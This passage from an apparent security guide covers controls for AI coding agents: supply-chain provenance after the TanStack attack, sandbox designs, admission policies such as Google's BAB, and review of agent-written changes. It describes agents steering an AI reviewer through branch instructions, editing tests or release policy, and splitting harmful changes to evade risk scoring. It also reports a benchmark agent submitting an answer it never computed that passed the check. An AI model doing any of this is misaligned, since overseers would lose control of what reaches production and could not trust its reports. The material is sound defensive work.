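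With that token, the attacker could get valid Sigstore signatures. The attestations listed the correct project, workflow, branch and builder, so a verifier that compared those fields with their expected values would have accepted all 84 versions.

The security company StepSecurity said the packages carried valid SLSA Build Level 3 attestations, and several other reports said the same. StepSecurity concluded that provenance identifies the pipeline that produced a package but doesn't show whether the pipeline was working as intended.

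The SLSA project replied that the attestations were valid but the build platform that produced them didn't meet level 3. According to the project, npm's built-in provenance reaches level 2, which doesn't require isolation between builds. The attacker had poisoned a cache, obtained the job's signing identity from inside the build, and used one build to influence a later one. Level 3 prohibits all three, so a platform that met it would have blocked this attack vector.

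The SLSA project has an interest in defending its own standard, but the standard's explicit rule against cache poisoning supports the project's position here. The attestation format has no field for the SLSA level, so users have to find out how the builder works to determine it. Many will probably assume instead that a valid attestation means the highest level.

StepSecurity's broader point also applies to real level 3 platforms, and the SLSA project largely agrees with it. If an attacker gets malicious code into the source or the trusted workflow, the platform will build it and sign an accurate record. A policy that checks only the build record can't stop this. Also requiring Source Track evidence would force the attacker to get past the reviewers.

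The project also says that SLSA doesn't cover whether a workflow's triggers are safe or its permissions too broad, so the misconfiguration that started the TanStack attack was outside its scope. Agents often edit workflow files, and one could make the same mistake without any attacker. A person who understands the build platform should review those edits.

A program's SLSA Build level doesn't depend on the levels of its packages, so a level 3 invoice reader could contain a package with no provenance. The levels are independent because otherwise no program could reach a level until all its packages had reached it. SLSA also doesn't grade code quality or protect users from a producer who deliberately publishes malware.

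Other controls could have exposed the TanStack attack. Both workflow runs that published malicious packages ended in failure because a test step had found a problem. Standard SLSA tools don't check whether a run failed, but the project says an alert on packages published during failed runs would have caught the attack within minutes. A company could add the same alert to its own releases with little effort. If the builds were reproducible, independent rebuilders would also have produced files that differed from the published ones, because they didn't share the poisoned cache.

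### Verification summaries

Checking all this evidence for every program and package is a lot to ask of each server. SLSA therefore defines a verification summary attestation, in which a trusted verifier checks the evidence once and signs the result. For the invoice reader, it might contain:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Subject | invoice-reader 2.4, hash 9c41… |
| Verifier | The company's release checker |
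| Time | 14:20 |
| Policy | Release rules, hash b2f0… |
| Evidence | Hashes of the attestations it checked |
| Result | Passed |
| Levels | Build level 3, Source level 4 |
| Dependencies | 5 at Build level 3, 15 at level 2, 10 at level 1 |

The verifier uses the commit hash to connect two kinds of evidence. The source control system's summary shows that commit 5e0b… met Source level 4, and the build attestation shows that the program came from that commit. If the hashes differ, the reviewers approved something other than what the platform built.

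Here the verifier would check 32 records: one for the build, one for the source and one for each of the 30 dependencies. If 50 servers each did this, they would make 1,600 checks per release. With a summary, the verifier makes 32 checks and each server makes one, for a total of 82. Signature checks are fast, so the bigger advantage is probably that the servers don't each need an up-to-date copy of the policy and the list of trusted builders.

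According to the SLSA description of the format, a software supplier can also use it to show customers that its program passed a check without revealing how it builds the program. This could help a supplier that is preparing a security fix and doesn't want to disclose the flaw yet.

The servers then depend on whoever controls the verifier. If the agent could edit the release policy to accept any branch, the verifier would sign an accurate statement that an unreviewed program had passed. The agent should have no access to the verifier's key, its policy or its list of trusted builders. Servers can also require the hash of a particular policy, so that they reject any summary made under an altered version.

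An empty dependency field means that the program has no dependencies, while a missing one means that the verifier makes no claim about them. A rule that treats the two alike could approve a program whose packages nobody has checked.

A summary can also become out of date. If a company had wrongly listed npm's provenance as level 3 before the TanStack attack, correcting the list wouldn't change the summaries it had already signed. Servers would still accept them because their signatures would remain valid. The evidence field is optional, but a company that fills it in can find the summaries that relied on a particular builder and check those programs again.

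## Running new code in a sandbox

A coding agent produces local builds too quickly for anyone to check each one, so the usual approach is to let them all run inside a sandbox. The administrator then decides what any program can access, whoever wrote it, instead of deciding which programs are acceptable.

In the invoice example, all 40 builds then run without interrupting anyone. If planted instructions make the 23rd build malicious, it starts like the others. It can ruin the sandbox's copy of the project, but it can't alter the compiler, and the sandbox contains no production password to steal.

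### A layout for the invoice reader

| Part of the sandbox | What the agent's programs can do | What someone still has to list |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system and toolchain | Read and run them, but not change them | The tools to install |
| Workspace (the project and temporary folders) | Read, write and run anything, including new binaries | The writable folders |
| Administrator rights | Nothing, because the programs have none | Nothing |
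| Production credentials | Nothing, because the sandbox contains none | Nothing |
| Network | Connect to approved domains | The domains |

Three allowlists remain, covering tools, folders and domains, but none of them names a program that the agent writes.

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar layout, built on Linux to test coding agents. The system folders are read-only, and the agent runs as an ordinary user who can't become an administrator. All network traffic has to go through a proxy (a program that relays connections), which blocks any domain not on a list of 205. The proxy runs under an administrator's account, so the agent can't switch it off, and a firewall rejects connections that try to go around it. Unlike the harness's command rules, these limits also cover every program that the agent's programs start.

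A team that copies a ready-made configuration should check that it allows new programs to run. The hardened container in Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* has a read-only project folder and marks its writable folders "noexec", so Linux won't start programs stored in them. This suits an agent that only reviews code. The invoice agent could compile its program in a writable folder but couldn't run it there, so it needs a writable workspace without "noexec".

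The agent may still need some credentials, for example to download the company's private packages. Anthropic recommends keeping credentials in a proxy outside the sandbox, which adds them to each outgoing request. The agent never sees the credentials, so it can't send them to anyone. A malicious program could still make requests through the proxy while the session lasts, so the package credentials should permit downloading but not publishing.

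### What an approved domain lets in and out

Approving a domain, like approving a folder by its path, allows whatever anyone puts there. Most of the 205 domains in Davidovich and colleagues' list come from the default list for Anthropic's cloud version of Claude Code. Their list includes GitHub and every address ending in amazonaws.com, where anyone can rent storage.

When the list blocked the usual source of an image collection, the researchers found the same files on GitHub. When it blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, they got one model from an amazonaws.com address. An attacker could also distribute malware through allowed sites, so the list limits where downloads come from much more than what they contain.

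Anthropic warns that a program may also be able to send out private files through a broad approved domain, such as github.com. By default, Claude Code's proxy relies on the domain name the program gives it and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so a program may be able to name an approved domain and reach a different one.

A short list reduces both problems. The invoice project might need only the internal package registry and the company's source code server, plus the model's address if the harness runs inside the sandbox.

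### Files that run later, outside

The sandbox's workspace is often an ordinary folder on the developer's computer. If the developer runs the 23rd build from that folder in a terminal, it has the developer's full access. A file can also run without anyone meaning to run it. For example, Git automatically runs scripts called hooks at certain points.

Some harnesses protect the most dangerous of these files. Anthropic says commands in Claude Code's sandbox can't write to Claude Code's own settings, the project's Git hooks or the shell's startup files, even when those files are in a writable folder. Otherwise, a command could add a hook that Claude Code would later run outside the sandbox.

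No such list can cover every build script, so the execution allowlist on the developer's computer remains useful. If it has no rule allowing programs in the workspace, it blocks the agent's compiled programs from running directly on the computer, but they can still run in the sandbox. This works best if the sandbox is a virtual machine, because the computer's allowlist doesn't check programs running inside it. The allowlist won't stop a script that the developer passes to an approved interpreter.

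The allowlist can also keep the agent itself in the sandbox. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* points out that Claude Code doesn't require a container, so giving developers one doesn't ensure that they use it. To enforce this, a company can use allowlisting or device management to block Claude Code from running outside the container.

### Processes, containers and virtual machines

A sandbox can use rules in the operating system's kernel to confine a single process (a running program) and whatever it starts. A container gives programs their own view of the files, processes and network, but the programs still share the computer's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel.

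| Type | Isolation | Time to start |
|---|---|---|
| Confined process | Shares the kernel, so a kernel flaw could let a program out | About 6 milliseconds with Sandlock |
| Container | Shares the kernel too, and depends heavily on its settings | About a quarter of a second with Docker |
| Virtual machine | Has its own kernel, so a program would normally need a flaw in the virtualization software as well | Under an eighth of a second with Firecracker |

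The first two times come from *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), which reports the median of 20 runs of a command that only prints text. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the command, and Docker's total time was about 44 times Sandlock's. The Firecracker figure comes from Anthropic and covers booting a stripped-down virtual machine, so it isn't directly comparable. An ordinary virtual machine with a full operating system takes much longer to boot.

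Sandlock is a process sandbox for Linux that needs no administrator rights. It has the kernel enforce every rule that can be set in advance, such as which folders are writable. A supervisor program handles decisions that depend on runtime details, such as which address a program is trying to reach. The supervisor can refuse the request or carry it out on the program's behalf. Wang works for Multikernel Technologies, which publishes Sandlock, so Wang's measurements of the tool come from its own developer.

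The difference in start-up time matters less than it seems. If each of the 400 program starts in the session counted earlier needed its own sandbox, Sandlock would add about two seconds in total and Docker less than two minutes. A harness can also start one container and keep it open for the whole session.

Slower running can matter more. gVisor, which strengthens a container by handling most of its kernel requests in the kernel's place, barely slows pure computation. But Anthropic reports that constantly opening and closing files can be 10 to 200 times slower. Compilers open many files, so a team should time its own build before choosing gVisor.

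Wang and Zheng ran ten checks of Sandlock's limits, such as trying to read a forbidden file and connect to an unlisted address, and Sandlock passed all ten. They don't claim protection against kernel flaws, and they recommend a small virtual machine for running hostile code from many customers. A virtual machine also seems the better choice for an agent that works unattended and reads a lot of outside text.

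Limits can be changed between steps more easily in a process sandbox than in a container. Wang and Zheng describe allowing network access while a package installs and withdrawing it when the test program starts. Their design uses the program's name only to determine when to tighten the limits, and protects the machine by removing network access.

They also split a task into stages with different access. For the invoice reader, one stage could read real customers' invoices without a network connection. A second stage could use the network but would have access only to what the first stage passed to it, not to the invoice folder. A team can have both kinds of protection by running a process sandbox inside a virtual machine.

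### What eleven agent systems provide

Many coding agents come without a sandbox. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven agent systems, using versions from July 2026:

| Isolation | Systems |
|---|---|
| Built in for Linux, macOS and Windows | Codex, Gemini CLI |
| Built in, but the user has to turn it on | Claude Code |
| Can run commands in a container or another isolated environment | OpenHands, Mini-SWE-Agent, Hermes |
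| None built in | Mistral Vibe, Pi, OpenCode, Aider, OpenClaw |

The researchers found that adding a sandbox is a choice that some large projects don't make. Hermes has about 642,000 lines of code but no operating system isolation for commands it runs locally. Its developers focused on other defenses, such as scanning files for planted instructions. OpenCode, with about 578,000 lines, relies on permission rules.

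Pi does not include a sandbox because, according to its documentation, a partial one inside the program "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". This argument has some merit, since even a well-built sandbox can cover less than its users assume. Users can add isolation through extensions.

Claude Code's sandbox, for example, leaves out not only the built-in file tools but also the hooks and local tool servers that Claude Code starts. Anthropic documents several defaults that a company would probably want to change:

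| Default | Safer setting |
|---|---|
| If the sandbox can't start, commands run without it | Refuse to start Claude Code |
| Claude can ask to retry a failed command outside the sandbox, and a rule that allows the command also approves the retry | Turn off retries |
| Commands can read most of the computer, including files that contain passwords | Block those files, or everything outside the project |

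An administrator can enforce the first two settings centrally. For unattended work, Anthropic says the shell sandbox alone isn't enough and recommends running the whole Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or the company's separate sandbox program.

### What strict limits cost

Davidovich and colleagues built their layout for Boundary-Bench, a test of how much security restrictions hinder coding agents. They paired 12 models with harnesses and gave each pair the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line jobs such as compiling software and setting up servers. Each pair tried every task three times at each of three levels:

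1. The agent has administrator rights and an open network, and can write anywhere.
2. The agent runs as an ordinary user, with the network still open.
3. The agent also has read-only system folders, the list of 205 domains and no way to gain further privileges.

Every pair solved fewer tasks and cost more at the strictest level than with no restrictions. These three had the most extreme results:

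| Model and harness | Change in success rate | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 with Grok Build | Down 7.1 points | Up 167.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with Codex | Down 18.0 points | Up 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with Claude Code | Down 18.3 points | Up 21.4% |

Grok 4.5 kept the largest share of its success rate but had by far the largest increase in cost. Its average cost for all 89 tasks rose from $46.20 to $123.49, or about 87 cents more per task. The unfinished tasks would matter more to most companies than the added cost.

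Some of the losses were unavoidable because seven of the 89 tasks were impossible at the strictest level. Six required changes to protected system folders, such as installing a program in a particular place, and one needed a file from Hugging Face, which wasn't on the domain list. The researchers showed that the other 82 tasks were still solvable, writing new solutions for 32 of them that stayed within the limits.

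On the 82 solvable tasks, the results across all 12 pairs were:

| Outcome | No restrictions | Ordinary user | Strictest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Removing administrator rights accounts for 5.6 of the 7.4 points lost. The remaining 1.8 points may understate the effect of the other limits, because an ordinary user at the second level already can't change most system folders, which is much of what those limits prevent.

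The agents rarely gave up when the limits blocked them. At the strictest level, trials that hit the network limit recorded an average of 10.5 refused connections. The researchers hadn't told the agents about the restrictions, so the agents saw only ordinary error messages. Listing the limits in an agent's instructions would probably avoid some of this wasted effort, although the study didn't test this.

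Persistence can also lead an agent to submit an answer that only looks like finished work. In the impossible Hugging Face task, the agent had to count the tokens (pieces of text) in a dataset. In one trial, it never obtained the dataset but submitted the right number, and the automatic check accepted it. The researchers suspect that the model had memorized the answer, but couldn't confirm it.

The study measured how much the restrictions hindered the agents, not whether they would stop an attack. Accomplish AI, a company in this business, funded the study and employs its authors. Three attempts per task are too few to rank the pairs reliably, and newer models may perform better under the restrictions.

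### When the agent builds its own compiler

To find out where the extra money went, the researchers ran GPT-5.6 Luna with Codex 100 times on each of two tasks, both with no restrictions and at the strictest level. The typical cost of a run roughly tripled on both tasks. The success rate stayed at about 84% for compiling the program CompCert but fell from 90% to 29% for training an image classifier.

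The researchers read all 200 restricted runs and attributed 97% of the cost increase to agents building substitutes. When the limits blocked the usual method, the agent compiled a toolchain from source or found replacement data elsewhere. This explanation comes from only two tasks and one pair, so other agents' costs may increase for different reasons.

The homemade toolchain also matters to administrators because the agent may be using an unapproved compiler from the workspace instead of the approved one in the read-only folders. This may be acceptable for local builds, since the sandbox limits what the compiler and its output can reach. The release build should use the approved compiler on a separate platform.

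Installing the missing tool in the sandbox's read-only folders usually takes less work, because one person does it once and every later session can use the tool. Davidovich and colleagues' results suggest a way to find which tools are missing. The 32 tasks whose original solutions broke under the limits cost an average of 2.59 times as much as before, and their success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. The 50 tasks whose original solutions still worked cost 1.14 times as much, and their success rate barely changed.

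A company can run its existing build and test scripts in the sandbox before any agent uses it. Each script that fails points to a missing tool or domain, or to a step that needs administrator rights. The administrator can decide whether to provide what is missing or leave that job to a person.

Agents also leave their substitutes where other programs don't look. In a task that required building the database program SQLite, none of the 36 restricted attempts passed the original check, which searched only the usual system locations. When the researchers extended the check to the workspace, 80.6% passed. A team's own tests could fail for the same reason, so it helps to tell the agent where to put any tools it builds.

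### Planning for a leak

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for the AI evaluator METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that isolation had failed in a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents. A design should therefore limit the damage if a program escapes. Neither the sandbox nor the machine that hosts it should hold production credentials, and production servers should reject the agent's local builds wherever they come from.

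Sandboxes also need protection from one another. Two agents with no direct connection can still exchange messages or files through anything both can read and write, such as a shared package cache, log server or folder. If several agents need the same service, the administrator can make it read-only or give each agent a separate copy.

### Checks before each session

A sandbox with a mistake in its settings can look exactly like one that works. Anthropic warns that its separate sandbox program starts even if the default settings file is missing, using built-in limits instead, so a clean start doesn't prove that it loaded the company's settings. The launcher should therefore test the limits before the agent begins. For the invoice reader, the tests might be:

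| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Change a file in the compiler's folder | Fails |
| Become an administrator | Fails |
| Read the developer's private keys | Fails |
| Connect to an unlisted domain through the proxy | Fails |
| Connect to an outside address without using the proxy | Fails |
| Repeat these attempts from a program started by another program | Fails |
| Write a file that another agent's sandbox can read | Fails |
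| Compile a small program in the workspace and run it | Works |
| Download an approved package from the internal registry | Works |

The last two tests confirm that the agent can work, and they also help rule out false passes. If the network is down, every forbidden connection fails and the sandbox appears to pass. A successful download from the registry shows that the network was up, so the refusals are much more likely to come from the limits.

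The tests have to run under the same account and inside the same sandbox as the agent's commands. Anthropic suggests asking Claude to run the test commands, because commands that a developer types at Claude Code's own shell prompt usually run outside the sandbox.

If any test gives the wrong result, the launcher should refuse to start the agent. Davidovich and colleagues did this, discarding the faulty sandbox and creating a new one. They also removed the files their tests had made so the agent couldn't find them.

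The tests cover only the settings in force when they run. Claude Code applies changes to its folder lists during a session, so anyone who changes those lists while the agent is working should run the tests again.

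## Admitting agent-built software to production

Software on a production server changes only when someone deploys a release. The invoice reader has 40 builds an hour but only two releases a week, so the server can refuse everything else without interrupting anyone's work. Nobody has to type hashes into a list, because the server applies an admission policy, a rule for what evidence an artifact needs before it can run. The server blocks any artifact that lacks this evidence.

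### Binary Authorization for Borg

Google has used a system of this kind, Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB), for years. Borg starts and manages programs across Google's data centers, and BAB checks each program before Borg starts it. Google (2019) described BAB in a paper published that December. In its current description, last updated in May 2024, Google gives the aim as reducing insider risk. Neither an employee acting alone nor someone who has stolen one employee's account should be able to run code that accesses user data. BAB applies the same limits whatever the person's motive, so the design also suits an agent misled by planted instructions.

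By default, code at Google goes through four steps on its way to production:

1. At least one engineer other than the author approves the change.
2. An isolated build system compiles it and signs a record of the sources, dependencies and settings.
3. The finished program goes into a container image.
4. Borg runs it under the identity of a particular service, which other services check before they hand over data.

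The owners of each service write its policy, and any change to that policy must be reviewed as a code change. The default policy requires that Google can trace the program back to readable source code, which it keeps for at least 18 months. The program must be built from code submitted to a specified place in the repository. Any settings supplied at deployment must have gone through the same review as code, because an unreviewed setting could make a reviewed program do harm, such as making the invoice reader send its results to a stranger's server.

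When someone submits a program to run, Borg's central controller consults BAB before issuing the certificate the program needs to prove its identity. If the program doesn't meet the policy, Borg won't start it, even if the person who submitted it has permission to deploy. A policy may change after a program starts, so BAB also checks running programs at least once a day and alerts the owners of any that no longer comply.

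In an emergency, an engineer can override the check with a special flag and a written justification. BAB logs the justification with a reference to a snapshot of the code, and notifies the central security team and the service's owners. The override also lets engineers deploy if BAB breaks.

Some services have looser rules. A service that can't reach sensitive data may only need its code to be traceable, and a few services have approved exceptions. Google also uses other controls for work that doesn't suit review before deployment, such as experimental machine learning code.

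Google asked a handful of service owners to volunteer before it made BAB compulsory, then found someone in each product group to take responsibility for the change. Lees and Chuvakin (2025), in *How Google Does It*, add that the company at first only logged violations. It found that its operations staff were spending more time fixing problems than preventing them, so new projects now usually begin enforcement after a brief trial.

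BAB checks that the code was in the right part of the repository, which Google says only "generally implies" a review. It doesn't check how well anyone reviewed the code, so the check at deployment is no stronger than the repository's review rule.

### The same check on Kubernetes

Many companies run their containers on Kubernetes, an open-source system similar to Borg. Google Cloud sells a version of Binary Authorization for its own Kubernetes service, and its announcement, *Deploy only what you trust*, says the product is based on Google's internal technology. The announcement explains that permission to deploy isn't enough because an authorized developer could accidentally put a test build into production, or skip the tests in a hurry.

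In the cloud version, each step in the release process, such as the build or a vulnerability scan, signs an attestation with its own key. The cluster checks for the required attestations before it starts a container. If an attacker takes over the vulnerability scanner, the container still needs the other signatures. Lees and Chuvakin recommend keeping the policy, the list of accepted signers and the attestations in three separate cloud projects, so that different people can control them.

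Kyverno, an open-source tool, can make similar checks on other Kubernetes clusters. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) points out that these tools don't normally determine whether a reviewer was independent or exactly what a person approved. Another system has to establish and sign those facts.

### One change from agent to production

Suppose the agent has fixed the invoice reader's date bug and the company wants to release the fix.

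| Gate | Evidence | Who issues it | Could the agent issue it itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A pull request from the agent's own account | The agent | Yes |
| Tests | A passing result for that commit | The test service | In effect, if it can edit the tests |
| Review | Two approvals of the final commit | Two people, through the source control system | No, unless it can use their accounts |
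| Build | A provenance attestation | The build platform | No, if the platform keeps its key away from the build |
| Verification | A signed summary that the release passed | The release checker | No, unless it can change the checker's rules |
| Deployment | A certificate to run as the invoice service | The production controller | No |

All the evidence has to refer to the same code, so adding a line after the review cancels the approvals. Koch adds that evidence should be tied to the version of the policy in force and should count only for what its source can establish. For example, a passing test can't show that a person approved the code.

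Running tests on a change before anyone has read it can be risky, because the test service may hold passwords. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, automated workflows don't run on changes from the Copilot agent until a person approves them, unless an administrator has turned that requirement off.

The build, verification and deployment gates establish which code is running. Only the tests and the review check whether the code is any good, and the agent may have written the tests.

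### A sample admission policy

For the invoice reader, the policy might read:

1. Run a program as the invoice service only if the release checker has signed a summary for its exact hash under the current version of this policy.
2. The checker signs only programs that the release platform built from the main branch, with no unfamiliar settings.
3. Two people must have approved the final commit. If an agent wrote it, the person who assigned the task may be one of them. Approvals from agents don't count.
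4. Deployment settings need the same two approvals.
5. Every package must come from the internal registry.
6. If any evidence is missing or unreadable, refuse the program.
7. In an emergency, two on-call engineers may together override these rules for 24 hours. They must give a reason, and the system saves the code and alerts the security team. No agent may request or approve an override.
8. Changing this policy takes two members of the security team. No agent may approve a change or hold an account that can make one.

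The time limit and the second engineer in rule 7 go beyond what Google describes. They make it harder for planted instructions to reach production through one person's account, and an urgent fix can still go out if both engineers are available.

### When one party is an agent

An agent can't be one of the two people in SLSA's two-person review, but other rules can let an agent's change through with fewer human readers:

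| Rule | People who must approve or review an agent's change |
|---|---|
| SLSA's Source Track, level 4 | Two |
| A GitHub project that requires one approval, for a change by Copilot | One, other than the person Copilot asked for a review |
| The same project with AI approvals turned on | Possibly none |
| The Linux kernel | At least the human submitter, who must review all of it |

The arrangement in the third row became possible this year. In September, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that Copilot's approval can count toward the number of approvals required. The feature is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had announced that Copilot could automatically review changes written by bots, including its own coding agent. With both features on, a project that requires one approval may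 be able to merge code that one agent wrote and another approved, without any person reading it.

The AI reviewer also reads its instructions from the branch it is reviewing. GitHub designed it this way so that developers could try out new instructions before merging them. But an agent could influence the review of its own code by adding a line that tells the reviewer to ignore a certain file. Administrators who allow AI approvals should exclude the instruction files from them, so that a person has to approve any change to those files.

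Open-source projects mostly allow AI-written code on condition that a person takes part. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026) classified 281 project policies in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* and found that 83.3% permitted or encouraged AI in code contributions and 67.3% required a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing or testing the code. Some projects ban fully autonomous agents. The Linux kernel's instructions for AI assistants forbid an assistant looking for bugs from sending anything itself.

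### How closely people review agents' changes

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests on GitHub. About 61% had no recorded review. Of the pull requests with a recorded review, AI alone reviewed 59%, people alone reviewed 10%, and both reviewed the rest. People therefore helped review about 16% of all the pull requests. Of the comments people wrote, 28% were instructions to an agent, such as to fix something.

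Many of those pull requests may never have been merged. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, looked only at merged ones and found that the share of agents' changes merged without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the rate for human-written changes. However, for 40.1% of the agents' changes, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had invoked the agent. Agents' changes get more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not.

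Reviewers may also relax over time. In *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), the researchers followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written changes, splitting each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half:

| | Earlier reviews | Later reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ended in approval | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Typical time until review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

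Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. But careful reviewers would also have found less to comment on if the agents' code had improved, and the study didn't measure code quality. Even so, its suggested remedies of rotating reviewers and having someone recheck changes from a long unbroken run of approvals are easy enough to adopt.

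### Should an AI reviewer's approval count?

The best argument for AI reviewers is that they find bugs people miss. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) gave AI reviewers 1,000 past changes to open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed, without telling them there was a bug. The best reviewer, using Claude Opus 5, named the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time, up from 47.7% for a model released about five months earlier. It caught 64.2% of the bugs that people had noticed only after merging the change, which had got past whatever review the project did.

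AI reviewers are also fast and always available. GitHub says a Copilot review usually takes less than 30 seconds.

But in the same study, success rates fell by as much as 25.5% on a large company's private code, where more of the bugs required knowledge of the wider project. Some AI reviewers also accepted misleading descriptions of a change, which is a serious weakness when an agent writes the description. The benchmark tested for accidental bugs, not for deliberately disguised code.

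A model that reviews code may have the same blind spots as the model that wrote it. *Broken by Default* (2026) asked models to review the security of 89 pieces of their own code, all with proven flaws. They recognized the flaws in 70 and missed those in the other 19, about a fifth. In small experiments with planted bugs, *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) found that detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending partly on how much knowledge of the business a reviewer needed to spot the bug. For example, one customer's invoices may put the day before the month, and an AI reviewer that has never seen the company's contracts has no basis for flagging code that reads the month first.

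Adding a human reviewer doesn't necessarily solve this. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which expert developers who received AI reviews found extra minor problems but no extra serious ones, and saved no time. The AI's comments drew their attention to particular parts of the code. Reviewers may do better if they read a risky change before they see the AI's comments.

An AI reviewer should be able to block any change, since a false alarm only causes a delay. But its approval shouldn't replace a person's where a mistake would do serious damage. Koch points out that a review by a language model can't establish organizational independence, which is much of the reason for requiring a second person.

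### Two hundred changes a day

Requiring people to review every change quickly takes up a lot of developer time. If agents propose 200 changes a day and each takes 15 minutes to review, the company needs 50 reviewer-hours a day. A developer who can read carefully for two and a half hours a day can review ten changes, so the company needs 20 developers. Requiring two reviewers per change doubles this to 100 hours and 40 developers.

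Sorting the changes by risk might give:

| Risk | Changes | Who reviews them | Reviewer-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 120 | An AI reviewer, with a person reading one in ten | 3 |
| Medium | 60 | One person for 15 minutes | 15 |
| High | 20 | Two people for 30 minutes each | 20 |
| Total | 200 | | 38 |

This takes 12 hours less than having one person read everything, and the riskiest changes get four times as much attention. But 108 changes a day go through unread, and the sample policy would block any release containing one of them. A company could write a looser policy for services that handle no sensitive data, as Google does, and keep the two-person rule for the invoice reader.

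Meta already sorts code changes by risk. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes per developer rose 51% in a year and the code in each human-submitted change more than doubled, while the share reviewed within a day fell. Meta's RADAR system combines fixed rules, a model that predicts how likely a change is to cause trouble, and an AI reviewer. It has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000.

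For Meta's own code-editing agent, RADAR evaluates each type of task separately. A task type qualifies only if it has caused no production incidents in the past 60 days and people have rarely reversed or rejected its changes. Each type also has a daily limit. The AI reviewer must be highly confident that a change is safe, and a single warning sign rules out automatic approval.

Developers reverted RADAR's changes a third as often as other changes, and RADAR's changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate. Because RADAR handles only the changes it rates safest, these figures show that its sorting works reasonably well, but not that AI reviews as well as people do.

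Sorting changes by risk also misses some harmful ones. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If ten changes were going to cause incidents, six would be in the high-risk group and four would get less attention or none. An attacker could make a harmful change more likely to be missed by having the agent split it into small, unremarkable pieces. The people who read one in ten of the low-risk changes should therefore choose them at random, and the agent shouldn't be able to see or change its risk score.

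A company can also save time by returning changes that aren't ready for review. Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026). Respondents were more willing to review an agent's change if it had a limited scope, a reason that fit the project, evidence beyond the automated tests, and a person to maintain the code after it was merged. An automatic check can enforce a size limit and require a named owner before a reviewer sees the change.

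### Signs that the gate has become a formality

Reviewers can keep producing valid signatures after they have stopped paying attention. A near-total approval rate is one warning sign, though it could also mean that the agents are doing good work. To tell which, the company can add changes with known flaws to the review queue and count how many the reviewers catch, as it could with harmful-looking commands. The release platform must refuse to build these changes even if somebody approves them.

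Short review times are stronger evidence that reviewers aren't reading the code. The typical change in Yang and colleagues' benchmark added or removed 189 lines. Someone who approves a change that size 20 seconds after opening it has spent about a tenth of a second on each line. The company has to measure from when the reviewer opens the change, because the time since the agent submitted it includes the wait in the queue.

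Exceptions tend to stay in place after they are no longer needed. In March, GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that lets Copilot's workflows run without a person's approval. A team might turn it on for one busy week and forget about it. Every exception should have an owner and an end date, and the company should track what share of its deployments rely on one. If engineers use the emergency override every week, the ordinary process is probably too slow.

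The most serious warning sign is an agent that can edit the policy, because it can then remove any other requirement. This access is often indirect. An agent may be unable to edit the policy file but able to change the script that installs it, or to add a signer to the accepted list. The security team can test this by logging in with the agent's account and trying to weaken a rule, approve a change and use the emergency override. All three attempts should fail and set off an alert.

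## Judging new code by what it can do

An admission policy allows or blocks a program based on who wrote it, who reviewed it and which platform built it. An agent's local builds have almost no such history, so it would be useful to judge them by what they can do instead.

### The argument that an allowlist permits everything

A short argument concludes that no allowlist can restrict a coding agent:

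1. A coding agent needs a compiler or interpreter to do its job, so the allowlist must include one.
2. A general-purpose compiler or interpreter can carry out any computation, given the right source code and enough time and memory.
3. The agent writes the source code.
4. Therefore, a list that includes a compiler or interpreter permits every program.

The second premise goes back to Alan Turing, who showed in 1936 that one machine can imitate any other, given its description as data. Python is such a machine, so if an administrator blocks an encryption tool because ransomware could use it, the agent can write the same encryption in Python. Some interpreters can block unapproved scripts, but an agent needs to run the code it writes to do much programming.

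The argument is right about computation, which only turns data a program already has into other data. But to open a file or contact a server, a program has to go through the operating system, which can block it. A Python copy of a file-transfer tool can prepare the same message as the original, but it can't send the message from a sandbox with no network access.

A private key is only a number, so a program could in theory find it by trying every possibility. With a modern key, that would take existing computers far longer than the age of the universe.

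Fred Cohen (1984) reached a related conclusion in early research on computer viruses. He argued that a system might resist them if it couldn't carry out general computation, or if it limited how information spread between users. He thought only the second approach, a limit on access, was practical.

A sandbox gives every program inside it the same access. An administrator could give more access to programs that would use it safely if a checker could tell in advance what each program would do, but no checker can do this perfectly.

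### Why no checker is always right

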